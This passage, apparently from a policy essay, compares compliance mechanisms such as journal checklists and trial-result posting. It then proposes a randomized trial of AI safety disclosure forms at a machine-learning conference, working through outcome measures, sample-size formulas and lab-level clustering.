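| Nature checklist | Revision | Editors, to an unknown extent | Probably more requests from the editor | Studies covering all four items rose from 0% to 16% |
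| Posting trial results, in general | After the trial | Registry staff and, rarely, the FDA | Fines that the FDA hasn't used | 41% on time |
| Posting trial results, for approved drugs | After the trial | The FDA also reviews the drug | Possible trouble with a regulator whose approval the company needs | All 41 trials posted |

The evidence is strongest for sanctions, because companies complied much better with the same law when they needed something from the regulator. The warnings suggest that even a mild sanction can work if people believe someone has noticed their failure to comply. A conference has similar power over authors until it publishes their papers. It could audit a random sample of safety answers and make acceptance conditional on correcting any false ones, as organizers did with reproducibility problems at STAI-X.

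The evidence for checking forms is weaker, because no one randomly assigned authors to checked and unchecked ones. The failure at PLOS ONE at least shows that an unchecked form can achieve very little.

Timing is the least tested of the three. Medical regulators can require registration near the start of a trial because they already have authority over it. Conferences have no such authority until authors submit a paper, but they could publish a safety rule a year or more before it takes effect so authors can plan for it.

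### Testing a safety form at a conference

A conference could test whether these conditions matter by randomly assigning submissions to three groups. Authors in the first group would get no safety form. The second group would fill in a form that nobody checks, and the third would fill in the same form knowing that experts might check their answers and require corrections before publication. Comparing the second group with the first would show the effect of asking, and comparing it with the third would show the effect of checking.

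PLOS ONE kept its trial secret, and most members of the ethics committee that Hair's team consulted thought it acceptable not to tell authors. Secrecy would be difficult for a conference because authors discuss submission forms with one another, but it could announce that it is testing different forms without saying which result it expects. NeurIPS has run experiments on its own reviewing, but rejecting papers under a rule that applies only to a random third of authors would be much harder to justify, which is another reason to require corrections instead.

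Organizers should choose three outcomes before the trial starts:

- *Accuracy of answers.* Experts who don't know whether a form was subject to checking compare a random sample with the papers, code and test records. The group without a form has no answers to compare, so this outcome applies only to the other two.
- *Safety tests added.* Readers count the safety tests in each paper at submission and in the final version. Authors in all three groups should learn about their form early enough to run new tests.
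- *Topics of the next papers.* Readers who don't know the groups classify what each submission's first author publishes over the following two years. They should judge a paper by its main contribution.

In an evaluation of Nature's checklist, volunteers took 17 months to assess fewer than 900 articles, and on some questions two assessors agreed no more often than chance would predict. A conference could use a language model for most of the classification, after testing it on papers that people have labeled. The conference would also have to keep a confidential record of each author's group for at least two years, much longer than the six-month limit that CVPR set for its compute forms.

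### How many submissions the trial would need

Changes of topic would be the hardest outcome to measure because safety papers are rare. Suppose that without a form, 2% of submissions lead to a follow-up paper on safety, in line with estimates of safety's share of AI research, and that the form raises this to 3%. The number of submissions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

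Here p<sub>1</sub> is 0.02 and p<sub>2</sub> is 0.03. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the form has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The first factor is about 7.84, the bracket is 0.0487 and the bottom line is 0.0001, so n is about 3,800. The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Share of follow-up papers on safety | Submissions needed per group |
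|---|---|
| Rises from 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| Rises from 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| Rises from 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |

CVPR's 16,000 submissions in 2026 would be enough for three groups of 3,800, but too few to detect a rise of half a percentage point. Classification errors would also increase the number of submissions needed. If a language model found 90% of safety papers but mislabeled 1% of other papers as safety papers, the trial would need about 6,200 submissions per group to detect the same rise from 2% to 3%.

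The formula also assumes that submissions are independent, which they aren't. Members of a lab share ideas and often choose related topics. If only one of two students gets the safety form, they may discuss it, and the other's next project may change too. Organizers should therefore assign whole labs to a group, for example by putting all papers with the same senior author in the same group. Papers with authors from several labs would need another rule, such as using the first author's lab.

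Assigning labs prevents some of this mixing but makes each additional paper less informative. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of submissions per lab and ρ measures how similar a lab's papers are, from 0 (no more than papers from different labs) to 1 (identical on the outcome). With five papers per lab and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.2 and each group needs about 4,600 submissions. With ten papers per lab and a ρ of 0.2, it is 2.8, and each group needs about 10,700. CVPR couldn't supply that many even with only two groups. Topics probably cluster strongly, since a lab that works on safety this year is likely to do so next year. Organizers could reduce the problem by taking each lab's past topics into account, or by combining several conferences.

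Organizers who don't want to give different forms to authors in the same track could instead stagger adoption, introducing the form in one track in the first year and in others later, in random order. They could then compare changes in tracks that have the form with changes in those that don't yet. But a conference has only a few tracks, so one unusual year in a single track could distort the result, and some authors might switch tracks to avoid the form. Randomizing the order across several dozen subject areas would give a more reliable comparison.

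If a safety requirement works mainly by changing what everyone in the field considers normal, a trial within one conference would probably miss the effect, because authors without the form would change too and the two groups would look alike. Introducing the form to whole conferences at different times would capture this effect.
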